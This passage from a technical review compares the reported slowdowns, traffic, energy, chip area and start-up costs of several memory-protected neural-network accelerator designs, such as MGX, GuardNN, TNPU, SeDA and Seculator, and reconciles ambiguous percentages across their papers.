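| SeDA and its successor, edge | 0.03% | Almost none | 28.3% | 26.7% |

MGX's reported slowdown rose from under 1% in the 2020 preprint to between 3% and 5% in the 2022 conference paper. By then, Hua and colleagues had changed simulators and added larger networks, including the language model BERT and the recommendation model DLRM. They had also described a tag for every 512 bytes instead of every 1 KB. The 2022 figures are better to quote.

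The 2020 training figures are especially weak. The accelerator in that test could not train networks, so Hua and colleagues used inference as a stand-in for the backward pass and left out the weight updates. The reported 0.2% increase in training traffic is also too low for the stated design, because one 8-byte tag per 1 KB alone adds 0.8%.

Averages can obscure large slowdowns in individual networks. In the TNPU tests, two networks with embedding layers, which look up scattered rows of a large table, slowed by 52.2% and 44.0% under the conventional tree. TNPU reduced these slowdowns to 9.4% and 10.2%.

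### Percentages with different meanings

"10% slower" can mean that a run takes 10% longer, or that the chip does 10% less work per second. If speed falls by a fraction s, run time rises by s / (1 − s). The difference between the two percentages is small when speed falls by 10%, since the run takes 11% longer, but large when speed falls by 44%, since the run takes 79% longer.

For MGX with 64-byte blocks on the server accelerator, SeDA's paper reports a slowdown of 10.93%. It also says that SeDA improves on earlier work by 12.26%. If 10.93% were the increase in run time, even removing all of it could not make the chip 12.26% faster. The numbers do fit if 10.93% is a loss of speed:

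1 / (1 − 0.1093) ≈ 1.123

MGX's run time therefore rose by about 12.3%, close to its 12.5% increase in traffic. The same conversion turns the 4.28% slowdown for 512-byte blocks into a 4.5% increase in run time.

The conversion also shows that SeDA's headline gain comes from a comparison with MGX using 64-byte blocks, although MGX proposes larger ones. Against MGX with 512-byte blocks, the gain falls to about 4.5% on the server accelerator and 3.0% on the edge accelerator.

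The effect of 512-byte blocks on traffic is less clear. The SeDA paper gives 3.59% for MGX on the server, but its wording could mean either an increase over the unprotected chip or a reduction from the 64-byte version. Under the second reading, traffic would be 8.5% higher than on the unprotected chip. The slowdown fits the first reading better, but the energy figures published in 2026 fit the second.

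The 87.6% improvement in energy efficiency that Xuan and colleagues report for the 2026 design refers only to the energy that protection adds. On the edge accelerator, MGX with 64-byte blocks added 12.9% to the energy of memory accesses, while the new design added less than 1.6%, and the drop from 12.9 to 1.6 is a reduction of 87.6%. Total memory energy falls by about 10%, and the calculation excludes the energy of the arithmetic units.

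The 2026 paper repeats SeDA's slowdown and traffic figures, although it chooses authentication blocks and encryption pads differently. A reviewer should count the two papers' figures as one set of performance results.

### Why GuardNN's slowdown ranges from 5% to 44%

Seculator's paper defines performance as the reciprocal of run time, so its "44% slower" for GuardNN is also ambiguous. The other figures suggest that it means a 44% longer run time. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that TNPU is 22% slower than an unprotected chip and that Seculator is 16% faster than TNPU, so Seculator would take 1.22 / 1.16 ≈ 1.05 times as long as the unprotected chip. The paper also reports that GuardNN is nearly 37% worse than Seculator, so GuardNN would take 1.05 × 1.37 ≈ 1.44 times as long as the unprotected chip.

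Comparing their result with others shows where the extra time comes from:

| Who ran the simulation | Design | Authentication block | Tag cache | Extra run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | GuardNN | 512 bytes | None needed | 5% |
| Xuan and colleagues, server | MGX | 512 bytes | – | 4.5% |
| Xuan and colleagues, server | MGX | 64 bytes | – | 12.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, small NPU | TNPU | 64 bytes | 8 KB | 9.0% |
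| Shrivastava and Sarangi | TNPU | 64 bytes | 8 KB | 22% |
| Shrivastava and Sarangi | GuardNN | 64 bytes | None | 44% |

Smaller blocks explain only part of the gap. They added about eight percentage points in the SeDA tests, which otherwise kept the set-up the same. The Seculator simulation also produces larger slowdowns for every design with 64-byte blocks. Its slowdown for TNPU is more than double the figure TNPU reports, probably because the simulation uses four-byte values, a smaller buffer and different networks. This discrepancy also affects Seculator's headline claim of being 16% faster than TNPU. If TNPU adds only 9.0% to run time, no competing design can be 16% faster, because even an unprotected chip would be only 9.0% faster.

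The biggest step in the table, from 22% to 44%, coincides with the loss of the tag cache. Eight-byte tags for 64-byte blocks should add 12.5% to traffic, but Shrivastava and Sarangi found that GuardNN moved 40% more data than Seculator. DRAM often delivers 64 bytes at a time, enough for eight tags. If the chip used one tag and discarded the other seven on every read, traffic would double. The 40% figure lies between these two cases, and Shrivastava and Sarangi do not break it down.

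A real chip could avoid most of this waste without a cache. When it reads blocks in order, the next seven tags are already in the 64 bytes it has just fetched, so one 64-byte register per data stream is enough.

Shrivastava and Sarangi reject 512-byte blocks because, they argue, such blocks force the next layer to read data in the order the previous layer wrote it, which they found impractical when every layer has its own access pattern. This objection is serious because mismatched tiles can cause large redundant reads, as shown earlier. But a compiler can often align the tiles, and GuardNN's prototype already writes 512 bytes at a time.

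For GuardNN as published, 5% is therefore the more credible estimate. A designer whose layers need 64-byte blocks should expect closer to 10%, or more if memory is the main limit. The 44% result is a useful warning about fetching small tags one by one, but it does not describe the design GuardNN proposes.

### Start-up time

Start-up time matters most when sessions are short. On GuardNN's FPGA, the key exchange and the import of VGG's weights together take 66.4 ms, slightly longer than the 62.9 ms the fastest 8-bit version needs to process one image. Start-up therefore about doubles the total time for a single image but adds little to a session of a thousand.

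Including start-up time in a test can also make the slowdown from protection look smaller. For TNPU, Lee and colleagues added the time to load the model's parameters to a single inference. The small NPU's overhead then fell from 9.0% to 6.4%, because the loading time lengthened both the protected and the unprotected run. They call this test conservative, which is true of TNPU's advantage over the baseline, since it shrinks from 10.0% to 8.2%. But the test understates the slowdown for a user who loads a model once and runs it all day. Papers should report the start-up time in milliseconds and the slowdown per inference separately.

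### Chip area and power

An area figure means little without the bandwidth the hardware can sustain. The MGX preprint estimates that an encryption and authentication core would add 16.3% to the lookup tables of its FPGA accelerator. That core handles about 1 GB/s, while the memory in the run-time simulation peaks at about 21 GB/s, so a chip with one such core might not match the simulated speed. GuardNN's prototype is built on the same accelerator, and its three AES engines add about 25% to the lookup tables. The prototype's microcontroller adds another 2.5% and takes 11.0% more of the FPGA's memory blocks.

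Protection takes up a much smaller share of the area on custom chips. Lee and colleagues estimate that TNPU's protection hardware, including its 8 KB tag cache, occupies 0.036 mm² and draws at most 17.7 mW. That area is 0.035% of the Samsung phone chip on which they modelled the small NPU.

Shrivastava and Sarangi report an area of 4,210 μm² (about 0.004 mm²) and power of 0.68 mW for Seculator. These totals include the AES entry once, although the design runs four AES engines in parallel. If the entry covers one engine, the correct totals are about 15,900 μm² and 2.6 mW. All these figures are estimates scaled from 28 nm to 8 nm.

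The area and power of SeDA and its successor stay almost constant as bandwidth grows, but this depends on the unsafe round-key pads described earlier. A safe version would need more area and power at higher bandwidth, as other designs do, though the run-time results could still hold if the designer added enough engines.

### Prototypes and the limits of the tests

GuardNN's FPGA prototype provides the best hardware measurements. Hua and colleagues tested four networks in eight configurations, and encryption reduced speed by 0.2% to 3.1%. ResNet slowed the most in every configuration. With 8-bit values, its overhead doubled from 1.2% to 2.4% as the number of arithmetic units rose from 128 to 1,024, because the three AES engines had to supply a faster accelerator. The prototype had no authentication tags, so these measurements don't include the overhead of integrity protection.

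The main performance comparisons for all six designs otherwise come from simulation, and none of the papers reports measurements from a fabricated chip. The simulations are also not fully independent, because the 2022 MGX paper, GuardNN, TNPU, SeDA and the 2026 design all used the simulator SCALE-Sim or built on it, and Seculator checked its own simulator against it. An error in how SCALE-Sim models data movement could therefore bias most of the published results in the same direction.

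The memory models vary in detail. TNPU's simulator caps the bandwidth and gives every DRAM access a 100-cycle delay, while SeDA's passes each request to a detailed DRAM simulator. Simple models can miss real overhead, as SecureLoop's did in the SquareLoop comparison.

Most of the networks are also old and small by 2026 standards. TNPU's largest workload has 75.6 MB of data, while a 13-billion-parameter language model at one byte per weight reads about 13 GB for every pass. TNPU's faster memory supplies 22 GB/s, and a data-centre chip such as the H100 has more than 100 times that bandwidth. SILK and SecNPU extended the tests to language models, but again in simulation.

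The older results are still useful for a first estimate. When a language model generates text for one user, the chip spends most of its time reading weights, so run time should rise about as much as memory traffic. With 8-byte tags, the increase should be at least 1.6% for 512-byte blocks and 12.5% for 64-byte blocks, provided the AES and tag hardware keeps up with the memory. If it does not, the encryption rate limits the speed, and the published averages no longer apply.

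These papers also do not show that the schemes are used commercially. A buyer who needs freshness should ask the vendor where the accelerator's version numbers come from and request measurements taken with integrity checking on.
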